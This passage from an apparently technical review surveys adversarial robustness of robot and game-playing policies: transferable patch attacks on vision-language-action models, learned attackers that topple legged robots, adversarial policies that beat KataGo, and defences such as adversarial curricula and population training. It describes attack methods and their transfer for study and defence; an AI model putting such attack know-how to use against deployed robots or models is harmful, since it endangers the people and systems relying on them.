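The patches were designed to exploit features that the source and target models share. They push the source model's internal description of the image as far as possible from normal, rather than aiming for a particular wrong movement. When Lu and colleagues left this out, the specialists succeeded in 85.75% of runs, compared with 61.50% under the full attack. They also found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a target model's image features from those of the source.

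The small effect on π0 counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, that any two networks trained for the same job share most of their weaknesses. π0 performs the same tasks from similar images, yet a patch that nearly disabled a model related to OpenVLA lowered π0's performance by only 6 percentage points. Some of that drop may have come from having an unfamiliar square in view rather than from a shared weakness.

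Attackers may not need access to any robot model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a patch attack that disrupts a model's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. The attack raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 53 percentage points more than a patch of random noise did. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (October 2026), Pang, Feng and colleagues built patches using only the public vision-language model from which a robot model descends, without access to the robot model or any similar one.

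Pang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA and UniVLA, which derive from the same earlier model, and π0.5, which derives from a different one. Their patches scramble the model's description of the scene, hide the evidence for the object named in the instruction, or do both. They report that the patches substantially reduced success rates, most of all on tasks that require locating an object precisely. A control is essential here because a patch of random noise covering 5% of the image was enough to cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.75% to 48.98% and UniVLA's from 93.08% to 67.55%.

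The attacks worked best when the patch was made using the pretrained model the target was built from. Developers' further training on robot data is much narrower than the original training on images and text, so it tends to leave the inherited features in place. Models that began with the same weights can therefore share weaknesses even when they are trained for different tasks. Broad training can't be assumed to remove these weaknesses when the broadest part of it was the shared pretraining.

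Some weaknesses may still come from the task itself. A camera-guided robot must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and *VLA-Hijack* (2026) exploits this need. It tests patches built on one OpenVLA model against eleven other models from three families. Changing the lighting or the table would not remove the robot's need to find its arm, much as no variation of Pong removes the need to follow the ball.

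Pang and colleagues found that their attacks had almost no effect on models whose further training had substantially changed the inherited features. The attacks also failed against models that produce movements through repeated small corrections, apparently because the corrections smooth out the disturbance. π0 produces movements this way, which may explain its resistance to OpenVLA's patches as much as its separate ancestry does.

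## Whether random variation covers what an attacker would choose

The weaknesses considered so far come from the features that policies rely on, but a policy can also fail because its training never included the situation an attacker chooses. Domain randomisation draws situations at random, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one. Random variation therefore protects a policy only if it produces dangerous situations often enough for the policy to learn from them, or if what the policy learns from milder situations carries over.

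### Average return and worst-case return

If $\Xi$ is the set of all permitted environments, the objectives of the two kinds of training are

$$\underbrace{\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]}_{\text{domain randomisation}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ J(\theta, \xi)}_{\text{robust training}} .$$

Robust training counts only the environment in which the policy does worst. These invented returns, for two walking policies on four equally common floors, show how the objectives can disagree:

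| Policy | Dry | Damp | Gravel | Ice | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 100 | 95 | 90 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Careful walker | 70 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 67 | 60 |

Domain randomisation would select the fast walker, while robust training would select the careful one. Making ice rarer widens the gap. If ice came up in only 1% of training runs and the other floors stayed equally common, the fast walker would average 94 and the careful one 69, but an attacker who can choose the floor could still reduce the fast walker's score to 15.

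Vinitsky and colleagues point to a compromise between training for the average and training for the worst case. EPOpt, an earlier method, trains the policy only on the environments where it performs worst. Over the worst half of the floors, the fast walker averages 52.5 and the careful walker 64. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) consider the plain average acceptable where developers can check that it predicts performance in use, but not where a robot has to work safely in conditions that carry little weight in the average.

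An attacker can usually do more than choose a floor. Most randomisation schemes draw their random values once, at the start of a run, while an attacker can push in a new direction at every step, depending on how the robot is moving. The worst case is then the worst of all possible sequences of disturbances, and there are far more of those than there are floors.

### The odds of drawing an attack by chance

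Suppose that one particular sequence of 20 pushes, each in one of four directions, topples the robot. If training draws every push independently, with all four directions equally likely, a random sequence of 20 matches it with probability

$$4^{-20} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about 9 in 10 trillion. A run of 1,000 pushes contains 981 places where the sequence could begin, but that only raises the chance to about one in a billion.

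Assuming that the pushes are independent is a strong assumption, because some randomisation schemes keep the same push for several seconds or a whole run. These schemes can never produce a sequence that keeps changing direction. But if the fatal sequence is 20 pushes to the left, a scheme that draws one direction per run will produce it a quarter of the time.

It is also unrealistic that only one sequence works. Real attacks have many successful variants, since a robot that falls under 20 well-chosen pushes will probably still fall if one of them is slightly off. If $N$ of the possible sequences topple the robot, the chance of drawing one is $N/4^{20}$, and $N$ grows quickly as the attack becomes more forgiving:

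| Pushes that have to match | Chance that a random sequence works |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| At least 15 | 1 in 262,000 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 72 |

In the last case, about 14 of 1,000 random test sequences would cause a fall, and training would include plenty of examples to learn from. If 15 pushes have to match, a million training sequences would include about four successful attacks, probably too few to teach the policy much. Calculating how much randomisation misses therefore requires some measure of how precise a successful attack has to be.

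### Learned pushes on a four-legged robot

The most direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained an attacking network to topple the robot ANYmal. The attacker received the same readings as the policy and chose a force at each time step. It lost reward for every time step the robot stayed up. Smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the joints guided the attacker before it could cause a fall. When the researchers rewarded it for lowering the policy's score instead, it failed to make the robot fall. They also penalised large weights in the attacking network, because otherwise it switched abruptly between extreme forces, which real disturbances rarely do.

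The simple policy that this attacker toppled every time had trained without random pushes. It never fell in 1,000 standard random tests, so its true fall rate in such tests is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

However, the random tests differed from the attack in how often the force changed, as well as in how it was chosen. One test applied a constant push, two changed the push every two seconds, and one applied a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The attacker chose a new force every time the policy chose an action. The random tests could not have produced the attacker's sequences however long they ran, so a fairer test would have drawn new random pushes as often as the attacker changed its force.

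Speed can't be the whole explanation, though. To compare the attacker with human volunteers, Shi and colleagues limited another version of it to five choices a second and let it also interfere with the robot's steering, as the volunteers could. It brought the robot down in 1.38 seconds on average, after about seven choices, while the quickest of the three successful volunteers took 4.0 seconds. Seven pushes in four directions allow only 16,384 sequences, so successful attacks may be less rare than the 20-push example suggests. But the real attacker also varied the strength of each push, which makes the number of possibilities much larger.

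The researchers then tested whether domain randomisation would close the gap. They trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, but the robot still fell when they trained an attacker against it with the same force limit.

To find out whether randomisation had helped, the researchers compared this policy with one trained without it and with a version trained further on learned attacks. They trained a separate attacker against each policy, then lowered the force limit until the robot stayed up, and repeated this on several kinds of terrain. The randomised policy withstood larger pushes than the one trained without randomisation, and the version trained further on attacks withstood the largest. The ranking could be wrong if training produced a poor attacker for one of the policies, which would make that policy look sturdier than it is.

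Randomisation can also leave out an entire kind of disturbance. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately restricted the random pushes to within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight back. The resulting policy was weak against pushes from the side. A first attacker toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Further training against this attacker fixed that weakness, but a second attacker found that the robot was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. After training against both attackers, the policy resisted pushes from either side much better.

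If a company trained every policy in a pool with the same restricted pushes, none would have been trained against pushes from the side, and one attack might topple them all. ADR would not necessarily fix this, because it widens only the ranges of properties that engineers have chosen to vary.

Randomising each kind of disturbance over its full range may not be enough either, because the scheme might seldom produce the harmful combinations. The much stronger policy from the DARPA competition resisted attackers that could use only misleading velocity commands, only false orientation readings, or only pushes of up to 15 newtons on the feet, but attackers that could combine any two of these toppled it.

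Further training made this policy more robust too. Shi and colleagues replaced the random disturbances with learned attacks 5% of the time. Attacks with orientation errors of 3 degrees had made the robot fall under the original policy, but the retrained policy withstood newly trained attackers with errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the physical robot. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

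None of these experiments measured transfer between policies. Shi and colleagues developed each attack using the policy it targeted. Their attack on the competition policy worked on the physical robot as well as in simulation, so training the policy not to rely on details specific to the simulator would probably not have stopped it. It is still unknown whether the same attack sequence would topple a robot running a separately trained policy.

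### Random and learned disturbances with the same limits

Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2025 by giving random and learned disturbances the same limits. Both could alter a humanoid robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its actions and the strength of its motors. The learned attacker also had information the policy lacked, such as the robot's true speed. The researchers trained policies in different ways and recorded how often each policy completed its tasks.

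| Disturbances in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

Training with random disturbances eliminated about three-quarters of the failures under random disturbances, but the policy still failed every time under learned attacks. The randomised policy may have improved in ways that a success rate of zero doesn't measure, by staying up longer or withstanding weaker attacks, as ANYmal's did. But at the full permitted strength, good performance under random disturbances did not predict how the policy would perform against an attacker.

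The 95.7% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues trained that policy and its attacker in alternation and don't specify whether they then trained a new attacker against the finished policy. If they reused the old one, the figure may be weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. It is also unclear whether a single attacker produced the zeros for both of the other policies. If it did, at least one of those results came from a transferred attack, possibly one that worked on a randomised policy. If each policy had its own attacker, the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

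Training on attacks also helped the physical robot on rough ground with no attacker involved. The researchers tested each policy 20 times each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of its 100 trials, and the one trained on learned attacks succeeded in 90. The largest improvement was on stairs, from 45% to 85%. So at least some of the weaknesses the attacker found also matter in normal use.

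### A badly chosen range and too few adversaries

Domain randomisation can fail even in the environments it was meant to cover. Vinitsky and colleagues found that a two-legged running robot did worse after training with friction randomised between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, randomisation produced the most robust policy of those they compared.

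Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that training for average performance had biased the policy towards slippery ground. But this can't explain why the policy's average performance over its own training range was lower than that of a policy trained without randomisation. Training that maximised the average would have found a policy at least as good as that one. The learning algorithm must have reached a poor solution, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimisation difficulties were part of the cause.

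Training against an adversary has a coverage problem of its own. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to push back against a north wind. It may then lose its balance when the wind stops, and it has no practice against wind from the south. Their remedy is to train one policy against several adversaries at once. If $\phi_i$ stands for the weights of adversary $i$ and $J(\theta, \phi_i)$ for the policy's expected return against it, the objective is

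$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \phi_i).$$

Each run uses one randomly chosen adversary, which adds its actions to the robot's, up to a quarter of the robot's limit. Nothing in the formula stops all the adversaries from learning the same attack. The researchers rely on different random starting weights and randomness during training to make the attacks differ.

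They tested the finished policies on eight combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the body, which none of the policies had met in training. These are the average rewards over ten random starts:

| Robot | No disturbances | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
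| Two-legged runner | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The randomised runner in this table is the one trained on the slippery range. For the other two robots, domain randomisation did best, though only narrowly for the hopper. This is unsurprising, because randomisation varied friction directly, while the adversaries could only interfere with the robot's actions. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they don't conflict with the humanoid results. They suggest that each kind of training protects best against disturbances like those it includes.

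The hopper's results improved as the researchers added adversaries, up to three, then generally declined as they added more, up to eleven. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each additional adversary left less training for the others, and they may have become too weak to improve the policy much.

### Combining randomisation with attacks, and the cost in caution

Domain randomisation is still useful despite these findings. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient on its own but that attacks can complement it. Their best-protected policies had trained on both, and random disturbances made up 95% of the mixture when the competition policy was trained further. Random draws are an easy way to give a policy broad practice, and an attacker adds the rare sequences that they miss.

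Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, use a similar mixture in a simulated kitchen, where an attacker leaves onions and dishes in awkward places before the run begins. The policy first learns to act in a disturbed kitchen roughly as it would in a normal one. It then trains on the normal kitchen, random rearrangements and rearrangements chosen by the attacker. Without preparation like this, a policy that fails completely under attack might never earn a reward to learn from. Other methods deal with this problem by starting with weak attacks and strengthening them over time.

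Training with too many attacks can make a policy over-cautious. A walking robot that expects a hard shove at any moment might take short, stiff steps even when nobody is near it. Shi and colleagues warn that this can happen when a large share of the simulated robots face an attacker during training, because the attacks make the robots fall so easily.

Zhang and colleagues trained some humanoid policies against an attacker that interfered at every step, and others against one penalised for each intervention. As the researchers raised the permitted strength of the attacks, both kinds of policy got worse at walking undisturbed. The policies trained under constant attack declined more steeply and ended up worse than one trained with ordinary randomisation. The penalty also needed tuning, because when it was very high, the attacker intervened too rarely for the policy to learn much from it.

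Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* that an overly wide set of permitted disturbances can have the same effect. Their method trains in a single simulated environment and lowers the estimated value of actions whose outcome is sensitive to small changes in the physics. It learns which changes matter most, which helps it avoid preparing for harmless ones. On a physical four-legged robot, the method could replace domain randomisation for standing up, but randomisation still worked better for walking. They suggest combining the two, since worst-case training might allow engineers to use narrower random ranges.

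Over-caution is most severe if an attacker can make the task impossible. Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a policy starts on a small platform surrounded by lava and searches for a hidden goal. The policy loses 1 point for each step without finding the goal, and a run lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into the lava loses 15 points and ends the run, even if the goal is there. An adversary trained to minimise the score always hid the goal in the lava. Searching the platform for the whole run would lose 20 points, so the policy learned to step straight into the lava. Domain randomisation led to the same behaviour, because most of the possible hiding places were in the lava.

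Their remedy, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), restricts the worst case to environments where some policy could reach a chosen return $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\lambda} = \left\{\, \xi \in \Xi \;:\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta, \xi) \ge \lambda \,\right\}.$$

The adversary receives a large penalty whenever it proposes an environment outside this set. With $\lambda = -10$ in the lava game, the penalty ruled out goals in the lava, and the policy learned to search the platform.

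Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots under random pushes, with the adversary setting the pushes' typical strength and variability. They used three values of $\lambda$ for each robot and compared the policies' worst results in feasible conditions. FARR did well in every case, but domain randomisation did well only for the hopping robot at the highest value of $\lambda$. However, FARR needs to train a separate policy in an environment to judge whether that environment is feasible. This is practical when the adversary chooses two numbers per run, as in these tests, but would take far more computation if it chose every push.

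## Whether a curriculum adds protection of its own

A curriculum of environments or attacks might protect policies in three ways. It might let a policy learn a range of conditions that is too wide to learn all at once. It might produce a different policy from the one produced by training on the whole range at once, even if both learn the task. It might also make separate training runs develop differently, so that the finished policies differ from one another.

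Suppose ADR varies both the friction and the roughness of the ground, and two training runs take different paths. In one, the robot meets icy floors early and learns to take short steps. In the other, it meets rough ground early and learns to lift its feet high. If both robots keep these habits once the ranges are fully open, an attack that exploits short steps will fail on the high-stepping robot.

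Researchers have used attacks to test the effect on learning directly, but with a curriculum of attacks instead of environments. The evidence for the other two effects is only indirect. No published study seems to have attacked both ADR policies and policies trained on ADR's final ranges from the start, although OpenAI compared how fast the two learn.

### A curriculum of attacks

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, trained Atari policies against observation attacks that grow stronger over time. They express the bound $\epsilon$ in brightness levels out of 255, so 25/255 allows an attacker to change every pixel by about a tenth of the full range. A plain curriculum raises the bound by 1/255 at a time and trains once at each level. Their method, BCL, works as follows:

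1. Start from the best policy so far and train it against attacks at the next bound. Do this several times, to get several candidates.
2. Score each candidate with and without attacks, and keep the best.
3. Test this policy at higher bounds, and skip any that it already withstands.

If $R_0$ is a candidate's average return without an attack and $R_{\epsilon_i}$ its return under attack at the current bound, its score is

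$$V = R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\epsilon_i} + R_{\epsilon_{i-1}}\right).$$

Ordinary skill counts for half the weight because policies that play well without an attack were more stable in later training. If a policy trained at 5/255 also passes the tests at 6/255 and 7/255 but fails at 8/255, for example, training skips to 8/255. A more cautious version of BCL never skips.

Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the finished policies with four gradient-based methods and recorded the lowest return. The table gives average returns over 20 games at the largest bound they tested for each game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

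| Game and bound | Best earlier defence | Training at a single bound | Plain curriculum | BCL, no skipping | BCL, skipping | BCL, skipping, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 34.0 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 250.5 | 586.5 | 1,307.5 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,335 | 1,195 | 44,275 |

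The Pong result is notable because the best earlier method had worked only against perturbations of up to 5/255. But in RoadRunner, even BCL's policies lost most of their score.

The plain curriculum did no better than training at a single bound, and in Pong at 20/255 it did much worse (−21.0 compared with −0.8). Raising the difficulty gradually was not enough, and keeping the best of several attempts probably mattered at least as much. The comparison is imperfect because BCL started from policies that an earlier defence, RADIAL, had already made resistant up to 3/255, while the plain curriculum started from ordinary ones. BCL also trained for far longer than the single-bound method. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because the plain curriculum needed about 25 rounds to reach 25/255 in Pong, while BCL with skipping averaged 19.3.

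Selection seems to matter most when training is unstable. In RoadRunner, a plain curriculum that used RADIAL's training method was stable enough to need only one run per level, and it scored 6,350 at 15/255.

These experiments also give a little evidence that the order of training can change the finished policy, though not in a consistent direction. Both versions of BCL reached the same bound, but skipping more than doubled the score in BankHeist and cut it by about four-fifths in RoadRunner. With only three repeats per method, some of the difference may be luck.

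Wu and Vorobeychik also tested two games with procedurally generated levels. In FruitBot, training at a single bound and BCL both greatly improved resistance to attacks up to 20/255, so a curriculum may add little when a policy can learn without one. In Jumper, BCL did clearly better than training at a single bound. Ordinary FruitBot policies had low or negative scores at 10/255 despite having trained on generated levels, which suggests that variety in the environment didn't protect them.

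BCL and ADR both measure a policy's performance and make training harder when it does well. But BCL's curriculum consists of attacks chosen to harm the policy, while ADR's consists of environments with random sensor noise. Wu and Vorobeychik count OpenAI's ADR work among methods that add noise in training, which they consider generally less effective against strong attacks. BCL also chooses between several runs at each step, which ADR doesn't do. BCL's results are therefore good evidence for a curriculum of attacks but very weak evidence for ADR.

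They also built every attack on the policy it targeted, so the results don't show how many policies one attack would break. BCL could even make a pool of policies more uniform if a company trained them all from the winner of one early round.

### Self-play as a curriculum of opponents

In *self-play*, a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, which makes self-play an automatic curriculum. In theory, this should also protect the policy. Consider a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $U(\alpha, \pi)$ be the expected score of an opponent $\alpha$ against a policy $\pi$, and $U^*$ the opponent's score if both sides played perfectly. The policy's *exploitability* is

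$$\max_{\alpha}\ U(\alpha, \pi) - U^* .$$

Idealised forms of self-play provably reduce exploitability to zero, and an adversarial policy can then do no better than a perfect player would. Training an attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might exist.

In practice, self-play can fall well short of the ideal. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock learns to beat its own copy by playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. It keeps beating its previous version without becoming hard to beat. Training can also settle on a strategy that no small change would improve, even though an unfamiliar opponent could defeat it.

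Gleave and colleagues found their adversarial policies by attacking victims trained through self-play, including the runner that lost to an opponent lying on the ground. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, while each adversary trained for only 20 million.

Some victims were easier to beat than others. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the adversaries learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games. Two other victims had trained in the same way from different random starts, and the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against them. Normal opponents beat those two more often than the adversaries did. Separate runs of one curriculum can therefore produce policies that differ in how easy they are to beat, although this doesn't show that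 they are vulnerable to different attacks.

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

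They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, but by tripping the runner up instead of confusing it from a distance. The new adversaries also beat the original runner. An attacker facing a mix of original and retrained runners would therefore need only one attack, even though the old attack no longer worked on the retrained runners.

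### A weakness shared by Go programs

These simulated athletes were not especially skilled, which may be why they lost. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned through self-play. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

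The researchers could run KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. They trained an adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary had its own curriculum, starting against an early version of KataGo with no search, then facing later versions and finally longer searches. Without this curriculum, it would have lost almost every game at first and had little to learn from, so curricula can help attackers as well as defenders.

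The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

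Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would normally have no chance against either program. The rates probably understate how much of the weakness the programs share, because the adversary planned every move as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

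A Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games and copied its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These games show that separately trained programs, each with its own automatic curriculum, ended up with a similar weakness. They aren't transferred attacks in the strict sense, because a person adapts to each opponent.

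Different stages of KataGo's own training shared fewer weaknesses. An attack trained against the final network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on the much earlier version didn't work well on either of the others. An attacker might therefore need more than one attack to beat a pool of snapshots from different stages, although the earliest snapshots would also be the weakest players.

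### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same strategy.

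Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two further defences. One repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, and the other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed against each defence. The result for 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that presents the experiments.

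| Defended policy | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
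| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from outside the series | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repeated cycle is the closest of these defences to a curriculum. In each round, the researchers trained the policy until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, using ordinary self-play for 82% of games to preserve its general skill. They then trained the attacker against the improved policy. With enough search, the final policy lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker in the series, trained with only 26% as much computation as the policy, still beat it often.

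That attacker also beat every earlier version of the policy. In a pool of the original policy and its nine successors, one attack would therefore cause most of the failures. SAR, which is the number of distinct attacks needed divided by the pool's size, would be low. The attack transfers partly because each version was built from the one before, so a pool of independently trained policies could behave differently.

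The defence made it harder for an attacker that hadn't followed the policy's development. The attacker from outside the series managed only 4% at 4,096 visits, even after much longer training. Tseng and colleagues found that training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited the variety of attacks the policy could practise against. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation.

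The vision transformer, which learned only from its own games, was a test of whether the weakness came from convolutional networks. The unchanged original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78%, even though the transformer searched far more. An unchanged attack can therefore make two policies look almost unrelated when they share a serious weakness that a slightly modified attack would expose.

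Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a policy that only meets opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never learn that such rings are dangerous. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games that Wang's team had supplied, the ring attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against Ju and Wu's convolutional network and 23.9% against a hybrid with some transformer layers. Self-play therefore can't be the only cause, although human games may lack such rings too. The hybrid's better result is encouraging, but the test used existing games, and the vision transformer also looked safe until someone trained an attacker against it.

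### Training against populations of opponents

If self-play falls short because every opponent resembles the policy, training against many different opponents might help. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* by training new attackers against the finished policy. This is a harder test than swapping adversaries between training runs, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, because each new attacker can learn to exploit whatever weakness the policy still has.

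They used two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's behaviour. The attack worked in Simple Push only after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals, which gave the attacker another way to confuse its victim.

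In each game, they trained a policy against $n$ opponents, alternating between training the policy and training the opponents. Every opponent trained for as long as the policy, so the procedure required $n + 1$ times as much training as the policy alone. For comparison, they trained other policies by self-play for the same 25 million time steps. They then trained three attackers against each of five victims.

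In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play policy, though some self-play policies resisted attack without any special defence. Attackers generally needed more steps against policies trained with 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations tended to protect better, but the results were noisy. In Simple Push, attackers did no better against policies trained with populations than ordinary self-play opponents did, and training with more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

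Training against a population can therefore protect a policy against new attackers as well as familiar ones, at least in small games. In Laser Tag, it mostly delayed the attackers. With 80 opponents, the defender needs 81 times as much training, while an attacker still has only one policy to beat. Tseng and colleagues consider populations promising for Go but did not test them.

A large population may contain less variety than its size suggests. Czempin and Gleave gave all the opponents the same network design and objective, and only their random starting weights differed.

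## Which differences between policies stop an attack

Different random starting weights are easy for a developer to introduce, but they leave the task, the network design and the training method unchanged. If differences among policies protect a pool, it matters which ones the developer varies. Suppose one recipe for broad training works well and every maker of walking robots adopts it. Each policy becomes harder to attack than the one it replaces, but all of them have practised in the same range of conditions for the same reward, and they may have settled on much the same way of walking. An attacker who finds a weakness in one could then probably exploit it in all of them.

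### The software monoculture argument

Computer security had this debate two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. Schneier, who co-wrote that report, returned to the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), explaining that if everyone runs the same software, one exploit can affect everyone.

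He then listed three flaws in this reasoning. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system that experts have secured can be safer than two that their operators know less well. Finally, two variants are little better than one, and a mixed network may be less secure because an attacker can attack its weakest component.

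A column in Communications of the ACM adds that the available diversity is often shallow. Programmers tend to overlook the same situations, so programs written separately can fail on the same cases. The column also notes that diversity improves reliability only if the system can keep working when one part fails.

Whether the weakest component matters most depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a working attack on any given policy, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

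| Policies in a fleet of robots | Chance that no robot fails | Chance that every robot fails | Average share of the fleet that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on every robot | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, each on half the robots | 81% | 1% | 10% |
| Ten, each on a tenth of the robots | 35% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Diversity leaves the average damage unchanged but replaces rare total failures with frequent partial ones. This suits a delivery company that needs most of its robots working, but not a company guarding a building that any single compromised robot could open. A more robust recipe shared by the whole fleet might cut the 10% risk to 5%, which would halve the average damage but leave a 5% chance of losing the whole fleet.

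The table assumes that the policies' weaknesses are independent, but the attacks that transferred between Atari policies and between Go programs suggest that the weaknesses often aren't.

### The angle between two policies

For simple policies, the overlap between weaknesses has an exact formula. Take two policies that each choose an action by the sign of a weighted sum of their readings, as in the stumbling example, and call their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. This time the attack has a limit $\eta$ on its overall length instead of a limit on each reading. The attack that lowers the first policy's sum the most points directly against its weights:

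$$\delta = -\eta\,\frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}.$$

The same attack changes the second policy's sum by

$$w_2 \cdot \delta = -\eta\,\frac{w_2 \cdot w_1}{\|w_1\|} = -\eta\,\|w_2\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\|w_2\|$ is the length of the second policy's weights and $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights.

Suppose both sums start at 0.10, both sets of weights have length 1, and $\eta = 0.12$. The attack lowers the first policy's sum to −0.02. If the cosine is 0.9, the second policy's sum falls by 0.108 to −0.008, so it fails too. If the cosine is 0, its sum stays at 0.10. The second policy survives whenever the cosine is below 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83, which means an angle of more than about 34 degrees.

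Here are the four policies from the stumbling example under an attack of length 0.11 built on A:

| Policy | Length of weights | Cosine with A | Sum without attack | Sum under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.017 |
| B | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.10 | −0.004 |
| C | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.059 |

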